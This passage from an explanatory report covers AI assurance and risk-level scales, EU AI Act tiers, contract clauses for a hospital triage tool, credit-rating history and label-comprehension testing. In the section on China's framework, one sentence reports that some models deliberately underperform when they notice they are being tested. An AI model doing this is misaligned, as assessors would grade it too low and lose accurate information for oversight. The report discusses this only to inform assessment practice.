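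The comparison is also limited because OpenAI and Anthropic revise scales that apply to their own products, whereas the EU regulates fridges but doesn't make them. Readers of the companies' scales therefore have more reason to ask who benefits from a change.

### Ratings that outlive the version they described

A fridge can keep its original rating because it stays much the same, but an AI model can change overnight under the same name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports tests of how language models from five providers judged pitches for new business ventures. The models favored an elite education in all 16 runs over 13 months, but the pattern of effects for one model changed within a year under the same name, making its earlier detailed results out of date.

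No provider had to tell the auditor about such a change. Providers announced changes on their websites, if at all, and an auditor who looked only at the model could not detect them from its answers. Notice periods ranged from weeks to months, and the provider had not kept to them in either of the two cases the researchers could check. They conclude that an audit result applies to a particular date.

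Products that act on their own have more ways to change. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls it "evidence decay" when a system no longer merits a claim because its circumstances have changed. It describes three common causes: changes in what the system remembers or looks up, the tools it uses, and its surroundings or workload. Lantern could stay at version 4.1 and still rank patients differently because the hospital updated its records software or a flu epidemic changed the mix of patients.

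Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding withdrawn automatically if an important assumption fails. They would also base the timing of checks on how quickly things change. Auditors would examine slow-moving things, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year, and review events such as a new release as they happen. Software would monitor the model's behavior and settings continuously. At AAL-3, certificates would also degrade automatically after any change large enough to affect the audit's conclusion.

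This works only if somebody is monitoring the company for changes. AAL-3 includes years of continuous monitoring, but an AAL-1 auditor usually leaves after a few weeks. For AAL-1, "automatic" would have to mean either that the company reports its own changes or that the conclusion lapses on a fixed date.

A certificate that lapses is also easier to understand than one that drops a level. Suppose an auditor examines Lantern's developer at AAL-2, and the developer then replaces the model. If the certificate drops to AAL-1, readers will assume that someone has done a basic check on the new model, when nobody has. A drop makes sense only if the remaining evidence supports a narrower conclusion about the current system, and the auditor would have to write that conclusion down. Otherwise, "AAL-2, March 2026, lapsed in June after a change of model" is more accurate.

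### What counts as a material change

Nobody has settled which changes should end a rating, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs criteria. One approach is to list events, such as a new model, a different filter or access to new data. This is easy to apply, but the list will include harmless changes and miss some dangerous ones. *Beyond Component Testing* instead asks whether a change could affect whether the rating's claim still holds. Under that test, replacing Lantern's biological filter would end its rating for refusing to help with weapons, but not a rating for how well it protects patient records, unless the new filter also handles those records.

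The claim-based approach is more accurate but requires judgment, and the company that knows most about the change is also the one that would lose the certificate. Aviation deals with this by putting the burden of proof on the applicant. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the DO-330 standard for software tools requires requalification unless the applicant shows that a change doesn't affect how a tool's output relates to the certification goals. The paper argues that AI governance documents have the opposite default, since none states when it expires and readers will assume it is valid forever. Anthropic has since partly addressed this by giving each Risk Report a coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication, though the date doesn't show when readers should stop relying on the report.

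Even good criteria can fail when changes are small and frequent. Suppose Lantern's developer makes two updates a week, each with a 1% chance of making the audited claim false. No single update looks material. But if the updates are independent and nobody repairs the damage, the chance that the claim still holds is 77% after 13 weeks (0.99²⁶) and 35% after a year (0.99¹⁰⁴). A rating therefore needs a time limit as well as a list of triggers. *R-BED* (2026) proposes reviewing evidence when its period ends or when something it depends on changes, whichever comes first. The review need not repeat every test, because much of the evidence may still be good.

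### How to revise a scale

The owner of a scale should first ask whether someone who relied on the old meaning would now decide differently. If not, a note in the list of changes is enough. If so, the level needs a new name or a version in its name, such as "ASL-3 (2026)". Anthropic numbers and dates its policy, but people quote "ASL-3" without the policy number, so the version has to be part of the name.

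New names can also mislead. In a report on its Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic uses "CB-1" for the ability to help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. This sensibly separates the ability from the safeguards, but the closest earlier threshold was called CBRN-3, so a reader who sees the number fall from 3 to 1 could easily think the danger has fallen too.

A conversion table would prevent that mistake. It should say where there is no equivalent, because a forced match is worse than a gap. For Anthropic's terms it could look like this:

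| Old term | Closest current term | What does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| "ASL-3 model" (September 2023 to October 2024) | A model with CB-1 capabilities, for chemical and biological weapons only | The old term covered other dangers and said which safeguards the model needed. |
| "ASL-3 security" (before May 14, 2025) | ASL-3 security | The current standard excludes more kinds of insider. |
| "ASL-4 safeguards" (until February 2026) | None | Anthropic now recommends strong safety arguments to the whole industry, but does not promise to meet that standard alone. |
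| "AI R&D-4" (March 2025 to February 2026) | None; the current threshold is closer to AI R&D-5 | The old threshold concerned one entry-level job. |

Old ratings should stay public, each labeled with its date and the version of the scale used. Deleting them would hide how a product has changed, and converting them to the new scale without saying so would attribute to the assessor a judgment they never made.

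Whoever announces a new rating should also say whether the product, the scale, or both changed. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for certificates that regulators could revoke, lists a change in the system and a change in the regulators' thresholds as separate grounds for revocation. To separate the two effects, an assessor has to rate the same version of the product on both the old and new scales at least once.

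Suppose an AI system called Lantern scored 74 for accuracy in 2025 and got a green label because the cut-off for green was 70. In 2026 it scores 78 on the same test, but the cut-off has risen to 80, so the label turns yellow. A hospital that sees only the colors will think Lantern has gotten worse. The new label could read "Yellow on the 2026 scale, green on the 2025 scale. Lantern's score rose from 74 to 78, and the cut-off for green rose from 70 to 80."

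Companies that revise their own scales also have to consider timing. Anthropic's reasons for the insider change might have persuaded more people if it had published them months before it needed to meet ASL-3. A company could announce changes before they take effect and have an outsider review any change that makes a nearby threshold harder to cross or a required safeguard easier to meet. It may have to act sooner in an emergency, but a change that tightens the rules can take effect immediately without raising as much suspicion.

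## Using levels in laws, contracts and purchasing

If a law or contract refers to a scale, revising the scale can change people's duties as well as their beliefs. Readers can decide how much weight to give a description such as "Lantern's developer has an AAL-1 audit", but a condition such as "The hospital may buy only from developers with an AAL-1 audit" binds the hospital whatever its staff think of such audits.

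The wording of an audit condition determines who has to act. If the condition is "the supplier shall obtain an AAL-1 audit", the supplier pays for it. If it is "the hospital shall confirm that an AAL-1 audit exists", someone at the hospital has to find and read the report. "The system shall be audited at AAL-1" doesn't specify who is responsible, so after an accident each side can say the job belonged to the other.

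The wording also determines who can change the requirement later. Suppose a customer's contract with Anthropic from April 2025 had required "ASL-3 security". If the contract meant the standard "as amended", Anthropic's duty would have shrunk a few weeks later, when the company excluded more kinds of insider from the threats the standard covers. Citing the policy by version number would have kept the duty the same.

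### Which tiers are in the EU AI Act

Summaries of the AI Act often show a pyramid of four risk tiers. The Act's articles define only one of these, "high-risk", as a category.

| Tier in the pyramid | Where the name comes from | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | The Act's introductory recitals and the European Commission's explanations; the article itself is titled "Prohibited AI practices" | A ban |
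| High risk | The Act's articles | A long list of duties for the seller and some for the user |
| Limited risk | The Commission's explanations | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-made content |
| Minimal risk | The Commission's explanations | No duties specific to the tier |

A seller who advertises a product as "limited risk under the AI Act" is using a category that the Act does not define. The tiers also overlap, since a high-risk system that talks to patients must also tell them it is an AI.

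The pyramid leaves out general-purpose models, which have their own rules. The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. So the company that sells Lantern and the developer of the model inside it can have different duties under the same law.

### What "high-risk" triggers

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under other EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's third annex, which includes hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage.

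The company that sells Lantern must then manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, and design it so that people can oversee it. The hospital must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, so a hospital can't tell from the high-risk tier whether Lantern ranks 95% of patients correctly or only 80%. It can find out from the instructions, where the seller has to state Lantern's accuracy.

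Sellers use a conformity assessment to show that they meet the requirements. For triage and most other uses on the list, the seller does this assessment itself. Some biometric systems need a notified body, an outside organization approved by a national government, to do the assessment. If Lantern also counts as a medical device, as triage software often does, medical-device law will usually require a notified body too.

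The seller then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods across Europe. By adding it, the seller takes legal responsibility for the product's compliance with the EU rules that require the mark. The mark doesn't mean that an official approved the product or that an outsider tested it. It also can't help a hospital choose between two triage systems, because every legal one will have it.

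A CE mark can rest on a limited check even when an outside certifier is involved. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold CE-marked breast implants while filling many of them with industrial silicone, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the company's business records, though they had to act on signs of a problem. The EU's newer medical-device law requires surprise audits. Most listed uses of AI will not involve an outside certifier.

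Lantern is high-risk today, but the duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lantern may belong to both groups, so its seller would be wise to plan for the earlier date. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, though those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A hospital that buys Lantern in early 2027 and wants the Act's protections should write them into the contract.

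### How companies classify their own systems

The seller normally decides whether its own system is high-risk. A system on the high-risk list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow preparatory task, and the seller has to document that judgment. Lantern's seller might argue that Lantern only prepares a list for a nurse. This would probably fail, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people, and profiling can include predicting their health.

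The German organization appliedAI and several partners surveyed 113 European AI startups in 2022. A third expected their systems to be high-risk, while the European Commission had assumed 5% to 15%. The startups may have been more inclined to answer "high-risk" because the survey also gave them a chance to object to the law.

In a follow-up, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI's own specialists classified 106 AI systems used in business. They judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not tell which class the other 40% belonged to. For *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), Hauer and colleagues had computer scientists and lawyers classify German AI products and projects, and concluded that the Act would regulate only about 30% of them.

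These studies used drafts of the Act and unrepresentative samples, so the percentages are rough. The 40% is probably the most useful figure, because if specialists with no product to sell can't classify a system, a seller with a launch date can easily choose the classification that suits it.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit, but only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that students checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because employers didn't have to publish that decision.

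### When a company's own tiers become binding

Some laws hold companies to levels that the companies wrote themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an ambiguous sentence in a framework can now determine whether a developer pays a fine. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project also accused OpenAI of breaking this law.

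The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models similarly calls for developers to define tiers for each systemic risk. OpenAI has tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. These tiers sort models by danger and are separate from the "high-risk" category, although both come from the EU AI Act.

METR (2025) published a sample framework for developers that draws mainly on the EU code and includes a section on risk tiers. METR warns that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. A developer could adapt the sample and have tiers in the expected format, but a regulator would still have to ask whether each tier starts at the right level of risk.

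### A Chinese and an American proposal

Two documents from late 2026 would have official bodies set the grades instead. In September, TC260, the Chinese committee that writes national cybersecurity standards, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework grades risk by where people use the AI, how advanced its intelligence is, and how widely people use it. Safety measures then have to match the grade.

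Scale of use counts towards the grade, so Lantern could move up a grade without changing if more hospitals bought it. If one hospital's contract named the original grade, sales elsewhere might then put the supplier in breach. The framework describes a different weakness in the intelligence criterion. Some models deliberately perform worse when they notice they are being tested, so an assessor who relies on test results could grade them too low.

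The framework is guidance, not law, but regulators may still use it. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview republished by a Hangzhou news site, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a ruler that regulators can hold up to companies. Wen adds that companies that follow it will gain credit with customers. A description can thus start to act as a requirement before anyone passes a law. An official quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio website, describes layered checks in which companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would do spot checks.

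The American document, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), lists no author, but Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, unveiled it on November 17, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Kelly wants federal agencies to set and publish hazard levels for AI models, and the safeguards each level requires, within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access, and test whether the safeguards match each model's risk.

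| | China's Framework 3.0 | Kelly's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What it grades | AI in use, by setting, intelligence and scale | The most advanced models, by severe hazards |
| Who checks | Companies, third parties and regulators | Federal examiners inside companies |
| Legal force | Guidance | None yet; Congress or the agencies would have to act |
| Effect on a triage tool | Could raise its grade because hospitals use it | None, except through the underlying model |

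Kelly's proposal defines no levels, and the two scales it uses as models are numbered in opposite directions. The US Energy Department's nuclear Category 1 is for the most hazardous facilities, while Biosafety Level 1 is for the least dangerous laboratory work. The nuclear categories also grade the hazard rather than the containment. The agencies would have to choose one approach or publish two scales, because a single number for both hazard and containment would repeat the early confusion over "ASL-3".

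Kelly argues that without a common scale, regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them, and courts will struggle to decide who is liable. The scale would also have to be public, because a hospital can't put a secret standard into a contract and a supplier can't work out what it would cost to meet one. The Trump administration finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that it was still secret on October 6.

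### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Buyers who want something to ask for today often turn to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023. It covers an organization's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for building or using AI. A certification body audits the organization, typically issues a certificate for three years, and returns each year for a smaller check. The organization chooses which parts of its business to include and explains which of the standard's listed controls it has left out.

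The certificate has no levels and doesn't grade any AI system. Lantern's seller could have an excellent procedure for recording and investigating mistakes while Lantern keeps making many of them. The certificate also doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act, for which European standards bodies are writing separate standards.

Vendors differ in how clearly they present what a certificate covers. When Amazon's cloud division announced its certificate in 2024, it named the four services covered, so customers could check whether theirs was included. In January 2025, Anthropic announced in a headline that it had achieved "ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI". It explained in the text that the certificate is for a management system, but a buyer who reads only the headline could easily think that someone had certified Claude's behavior.

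Large buyers use the certificate mainly to screen suppliers. Microsoft, for example, asks for it as evidence from some companies in its supplier program that provide AI systems. This makes sense if the buyer has hundreds of suppliers and would otherwise send each a long questionnaire, but it is a mistake to let the certificate replace a test of the product.

### Evidence from procurement

There appear to be no published studies of whether buyers who demand an AI assurance level get better systems. The nearest precedent is probably the US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which grades contractors' security at three levels and lets the department set the required level in each contract. Level 2 covers 110 requirements and can be assessed by either the contractor or an outside organization. A contract that said only "Level 2" would treat the two kinds of assessment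 as equal, so the department also has to state in its contracts which one it requires.

A contractor's self-reported score can be far from the score an outside assessor gives. Under earlier rules, contractors reported their own scores on the same 110 requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110. The contractor MORSECORP reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired scored it at −142, but the company did not correct the figure until June 2023, after it had received a subpoena. The US Justice Department announced a $4.6 million settlement with the company in 2025. One case can't show how common such errors are, but it shows the value of tying a score to a legal claim, because the government could recover money when the score was wrong.

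An assurance requirement also has to cover the different ways organizations acquire AI. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and found that the cities acquired some AI tools outside the formal purchasing process, for instance because the tools were cheap or free. Similarly, a hospital could require an audit for Lantern and then receive an unaudited triage feature in the next update to its records software.

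### What happened when rules relied on credit ratings

Credit ratings grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, from AAA down, with BBB− and above known as "investment grade". In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds rated below roughly that level. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against debt rated highly by agencies it recognized. Other regulators also used ratings in their rules for money-market funds and insurers. Ratings therefore affected who could buy a bond, as well as what investors thought of it.

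Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, separated the effect of a rating's legal status from the effect of the information it contains. The Canadian agency DBRS was already rating American companies when the SEC recognized it in 2003, which changed the legal status of its ratings but not the information in them. Afterward, borrowing costs fell for companies that DBRS rated more highly than other agencies did, by about 0.39 percentage points for each step of difference.

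Companies also bought ratings for their legal effect. In *Tiebreaker* (2012), Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann found that a third rating mattered most when the two biggest agencies disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade. The third rating added no significant information about credit quality.

Rating shopping happens when an issuer approaches several agencies and hires the most generous. Bongaerts and colleagues found no support for it in ordinary company bonds, but the evidence is stronger for the complex securities that banks built from mortgages and other loans. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that these securities were more likely to be downgraded later if only one agency had rated them, as we would expect if issuers had dropped the stricter agencies.

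Inflated grades were a problem even without ratings shopping. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 packages of debt and found that a leading agency often gave AAA to a larger share of the package than its own main model supported. The packages with the biggest upward adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006, 83% were eventually downgraded, according to the official US inquiry into the crisis. Some of the inflation was honest error about how far house prices could fall, but that doesn't easily explain why the weakest packages got the largest upward adjustments.

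The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules and write their own tests of creditworthiness. It also set up an SEC office to inspect the rating agencies every year and made them easier to sue. Issuers still choose and pay the rating agencies. Congress asked the SEC to study a system in which an independent board would assign them, but the SEC never created such a system.

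The Dodd-Frank Act may have made credit rating agencies more cautious without making them more accurate. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that after it passed, corporate bond ratings were lower, false warnings were more common and downgrades were less informative. An AI auditor who can be sued only for missing a danger could likewise give every developer an unfavorable report.

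Credit ratings differ from AI assurance levels in several ways. Enough borrowers default each year for anyone to check whether AAA debt is safer than BBB, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. A credit rating is a forecast, while an assurance level describes the work an auditor has done. An auditor who inflated AAL-1 to AAL-2 would have to claim access that the developer could deny giving, so it is easier to please a client by reporting the true level and a more favorable conclusion. On capability scales, developers usually want a lower grade. The lesson from credit ratings that applies best to AI is that a legal cut-off creates demand for a grade even among people who learn nothing from it.

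### Questions for a buyer

A buyer can work through these questions in order, and should drop the requirement if the first has no good answer:

1. Which decision will the level help us make? For Lantern, it is whether to let the system rank patients.
2. Which scale do we mean, in which edition, and does a higher level mean more danger, more protection or a deeper check?
3. What claim did the assessor examine, and was the conclusion favorable?
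4. Did the assessor examine the version and setup that we will use?
5. Who chose and paid the assessor, and has the supplier disclosed any earlier attempts?
6. Which changes would end the result, and who has to tell us about them?
7. How many suppliers can meet the requirement, and what will we do if none can?

Few AI audits exist, so a hospital that demanded AAL-2 today might receive no bids, or only bids from vendors that used the term loosely.

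### Rewriting "Level 2 or above"

A hospital's first draft of a contract clause might read, "The AI system shall be certified to Level 2 or above." A supplier could meet it with a self-assessed cybersecurity certificate, an audit of some other product, or an AAL-2 report showing that the safeguards were failing. The phrase "or above" is suitable only if higher levels are better. On a capability scale, the clause would require a more dangerous model.

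The version below uses invented figures, which the hospital's clinicians would have to replace.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Before delivery, the Supplier shall give the Hospital a report in which an independent auditor concludes that Lantern puts at least 95% of patients who need immediate care in its most urgent category, and no more than 20% of other patients. |
| Scope | The auditor shall test Lantern on adults and children, with the settings in Schedule 1 and a connection to the Hospital's records software. |
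| Version | The report shall cover Lantern 3.2 running on model version 4.1. |
| Depth | The auditor shall test at least 500 patients' records from each group, inspect Lantern's logs directly, and repeat a sample of the Supplier's own tests. A report at any assurance level meets this clause only if it supports the claim. |
| Date | The auditor shall finish testing no more than six months before delivery. The conclusion lapses 12 months after testing ends. |
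| Re-audit triggers | The Supplier shall give 30 days' notice before changing the model, its filters or the settings. The Hospital shall give the same notice before changing its records software. If the change could affect the claim, the Supplier shall obtain a new conclusion before the Hospital uses the changed system. |
| Remedy | If the Supplier has no current conclusion, the Hospital may stop using Lantern and withhold its fees. |

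The claim needs both percentages because a system that labelled every patient urgent would meet the first. The minimum of 500 urgent patients limits sampling error. If Lantern catches 95% of 500 urgent patients, the sampling error is about 2 percentage points either way, compared with about 6 for 50 patients.

The new clause uses methods from AAL-2 but doesn't require the level itself, because the AALs are for companies that build leading AI models and Lantern's seller only built a product on top of such a model. If the hospital also wants to know about the underlying model, it can ask for the developer's latest audit under a separate heading, with its own claim and date.

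A small supplier might still be unable to afford an independent audit. The hospital could then run Lantern for three months without showing its rankings to the nurses, and afterward compare the rankings with what the patients turned out to need. This trial would take staff time, and the hospital would learn nothing from it about the developer. But it would test the version the hospital would use, in its own building, on the decision it has to make.

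## Testing whether readers understand a level

Whoever writes Lantern's label can test the wording on readers, just as a hospital can try Lantern out before relying on it. The FDA sometimes requires companies to test proposed labels for nonprescription drugs on consumers, according to its *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010). A limited search in December 2026 found no published test of how people read AALs, ASLs, OpenAI's levels or the EU's risk tiers. The closest tests are of security and privacy labels for internet-connected devices such as cameras, speakers and light bulbs.

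### What people understood on device labels

Singapore's security label has one to four asterisks, which The Straits Times (2020) said show the tiers of testing and assessment a product has undergone. A Level 1 device meets three basic requirements, and a Level 2 device meets 13. Levels 3 and 4 have the same 13 requirements but add tests by an independent laboratory. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 is therefore much like a step on an assurance scale.

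The Australian government's behavioral economics team, BETA, borrowed the four-level design for an experiment reported in *Stay Smart* (2022), in which 5,943 adults shopped online for imaginary smart devices. Each person chose ten times among three devices that differed in price, features and label. A random third of the participants saw labels with one to four shields and a word such as "baseline". The others saw the date until which the device would get security updates, either in plain text or with an icon.

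People were 19 percentage points more likely to choose a device labeled with shields than an unlabeled one, the largest effect of the three label designs. Afterward, they marked statements about the shields as true or false, or said they didn't know.

| Statement | Correct answer | Share who answered "true" |
|---|---|---|
| More shields mean stronger security | True | 80% |
| One "baseline" shield means poor security | False | 49% |
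| Four shields are four times as secure as one | False | 56% |
| The device has won a security award | False | 24% |
| The device can never be hacked | False | 14% |

The most persuasive label was also misunderstood more. About 85% of people understood the update dates, but a third wrongly thought the date came with an extended warranty. The icon also influenced people separately from the text. An expired date in plain text made a device no more attractive than an unlabeled one, but with the icon beside it, the same date made people 4 points more likely to choose the device.

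BETA counted "more shields mean stronger security" as correct because it had designed its label to grade security. That answer would be only partly right on Singapore's own scale and wrong on an AAL scale. If people read AALs as they read the shields, 80% would make the most important mistake, which is to assume that a higher level means stronger security.

In *IoT labels' impact on security and privacy concerns*, Chiang, Emami-Naeini and Cobb showed 179 Americans a smart speaker's box and described a labeling scheme modeled on Germany's, Finland's or Singapore's. Germany accepts the manufacturer's own evidence, while Finland requires an audit by an independent laboratory. Without a label, more than 75% of participants were at least somewhat concerned about the product's security, compared with fewer than 45% with one. Requiring an independent audit rather than the manufacturer's own evidence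 made no measurable difference.

Some readers may not know what an audit involves. For *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues surveyed 1,371 Americans about single lines from a proposed label, each with a plain explanation beside it. The line about internal and external security audits produced the most wrong answers, with 22% of those who saw it failing a question that the explanation answered. Of the 125 people who saw that line, 31 wanted to know who the auditors were and what information they could see. Another 14 said that audits were standard practice, so this one added nothing.

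In the same survey, 78% said that "average time to patch: 1 month" made the device riskier, and most participants wanted fixes within a few days. The researchers had expected the phrase to reassure people, because industry guidelines allow a month for fixing the most severe flaws. An AI auditor who writes "three-week check" could also misjudge how readers will take it, since someone who doesn't know how long audits take may find three weeks impressively long.

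### Whether anyone opens the details

Many label designers put a few facts on the package and the rest behind a link or a QR code. In *Ask the Experts*, Emami-Naeini, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) chose the contents of such a layered label with 22 privacy and security specialists, then showed it to 15 consumers. All 15 understood the first layer, though they didn't see the risk in a camera storing video that identifies people. Parts of the second layer, such as the list of open network ports, meant little to some. Most still wanted the details kept, and one said that journalists and consumer groups would use them.

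The interviewers opened the second layer for the participants, so the interviews couldn't show whether people would open it themselves. A later experiment suggests most won't. *Is a Trustmark and QR Code Enough?* tested three labels on 518 people who had bought connected devices. The simplest label had only a government trust mark and a QR code. Cranor, Agarwal and Emami-Naeini (2024), in *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers*, report that few participants scanned the code. A short lesson helped people understand what the code was for but made them only slightly more likely to scan it. Most people who saw the two fuller labels answered questions about them correctly.

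People who assume they already know what a label means have no reason to look further. Lantern's "AAL-1" label therefore has to appear beside a statement that nobody checked its ranking of patients. The detailed layer is still worth publishing for specialists, who can warn everyone else if they find a problem.

### A procedure for testing a level

The assessors first write down what a reader should and shouldn't conclude from the level. If they can't agree, the wording isn't ready for the public. They should also list the errors readers are likely to make, and about 15 interviews with readers are an inexpensive way to find more. If one reader in five makes a particular mistake, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 15 will make it (1 − 0.8¹⁵). But 15 interviews are far too few to estimate how common each error is.

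Next, the designer recruits each kind of reader who will use the level. For Lantern, these are hospital buyers, nurses, officials and the developer's own staff. People who use AI every day cannot stand in for specialists. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of 960 Americans, suggests that people can be good at using these tools without knowing about harmful ways companies develop them. The designer also should not recruit only likely customers. The market research magazine Quirk's reports, from experience with drug labels, that target consumers may read less attentively, which cancels out any advantage from familiarity.

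The designer then assigns the wordings at random. Suppose Lantern's seller wants to compare these two:

- **Wording A:** "Independently audited: AAL-1."
- **Wording B:** "Basic outside check (AAL-1, the lowest of four levels). The auditor looked for help with known biological weapons and found none. Nobody outside the company has checked how well Lantern ranks patients."

Each reader should make a choice before answering questions about the label, as BETA's shoppers did, because the questions can draw attention to gaps. The label stays on the screen throughout so the test measures understanding rather than memory.

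| Question | Assessors' answer | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Would you approve Lantern for your emergency department? | None; compare the answers between wordings | None |
| What did the auditor check? | Whether the model helps with known biological weapons | Whether Lantern is safe for patients |
| What did the auditor not check? | Ranking of patients, protection of records, the hospital's own setup | Nothing important |
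| Of 100 models with this result, how many would still help a novice who used more advanced methods of attack? | A range, such as 10 to 30 | None |
| Product X has a clean AAL-1 report and product Y a clean AAL-3 report. Which is safer? | The levels alone don't show this | Y, because 3 is higher |

Readers could get the last question right by choosing "can't tell" whenever they are unsure. The designer should therefore add a comparison with a clear answer, such as two products that are identical except that one passed a test and the other failed it.

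The approval question has no correct answer, but it becomes more informative if half the readers see a good report and the other half see a report of a serious failure. Suppose that with wording A, 70% of readers approve Lantern after the good report and 65% after the bad one, while with wording B the figures are 60% and 20%. Wording A gets Lantern approved more often, but wording B is much better at helping readers tell a good report from a bad one.

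Readers should also say how confident they are in each answer, because someone who is confidently wrong is less likely to ask for help. Confidence ratings can't replace the other questions, though. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on warnings about AI health advice, measured trust, preference for the AI over an existing alternative, and confidence in judging when to rely on the AI. Someone can become more confident in that judgment without getting better at it.

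Asking people which label they prefer is even less useful. In BETA's experiment, 70% of those who had shopped with the shields preferred them, compared with 50% of participants overall, so their preferences partly reflected familiarity.

### Measuring the expectation gap

To measure the expectation gap, several assessors independently answer the same questions as the readers. Suppose the assessors estimate on average that 20 of 100 models with Lantern's result would still help a determined novice. Readers of wording A say 5, and readers of wording B say 16. The gap is 15 models with wording A and 4 with wording B, and both groups of readers are too reassured.

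An average can hide disagreement among readers. If half say 0 and half say 40, their average of 20 matches the assessors' average, although no reader came close to it. The designer should therefore also report how many readers gave an answer within the assessors' range.

The assessors' answers are only a benchmark, because nobody knows how many such models would fail. Questions about scope have less of this problem, since the auditor knows what the audit covered, so they are the ones to keep if time allows only a few.

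### How many readers a test needs

Suppose 60% of buyers who read wording A know that the auditor didn't check the ranking of patients, and wording B would raise this to 75%. The designer wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (the test's power), using a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. The number of readers needed for each wording is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.675 × 0.325) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25)]² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 152

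The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.675 is the average of the two proportions, 0.325 is the remainder, and 0.15 is the difference to detect. Comparing two wordings takes 304 readers, or 152 per wording, and testing them separately on buyers, nurses, officials and developers would take 1,216. Detecting a smaller improvement takes far more readers, with 356 per wording for a rise from 60% to 70% and about 1,470 per wording for a rise to 65%.

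With only 50 readers per wording, the test would detect the 15-point improvement about 36% of the time. It would also tend to overestimate any improvement it detected, because with groups that small, the measured difference has to reach about 18 points to be statistically significant.

Chiang and colleagues compared audits with self-assessment in a small trial, with about 26 people in each of seven conditions. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of an audit runs from cutting the odds of greater security concern by almost half to raising them by about 70%. People may well ignore who did the checking, but a result this uncertain can't establish that. The trial also didn't test whether participants had understood the description of the scheme.

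Designers also need to recruit extra readers, because some answers will be unusable. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on describing AI in human terms, recruited 900 people and kept the 815 who got at least seven of nine reading questions right. That is reasonable for studying how a text affects people who have read it. But a label test measures how many people misunderstand the label, so those who fail the questions have to stay in the analysis. Any attention check should come before the label and be unrelated to it. If 10% of people fail that check, the designer has to recruit 169 per wording to keep 152.

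Some answers may not come from people. When Emami-Naeini and colleagues piloted their 2020 survey on 50 participants, more than half the written answers were irrelevant words such as "nice", so they added a check for bots. AI agents have made automated answers harder to screen out, as the title of *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) suggests. An agent would probably answer questions about a label well, so it could make a confusing label look clear. For Lantern, the designer could avoid most of this risk by testing the label with some nurses and buyers in person.

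Few officials or purchasing managers will have time to take part in testing. If only 20 are available, the designer should interview them and report their errors, without claiming that one wording worked better than the other.

### What a test can't reproduce

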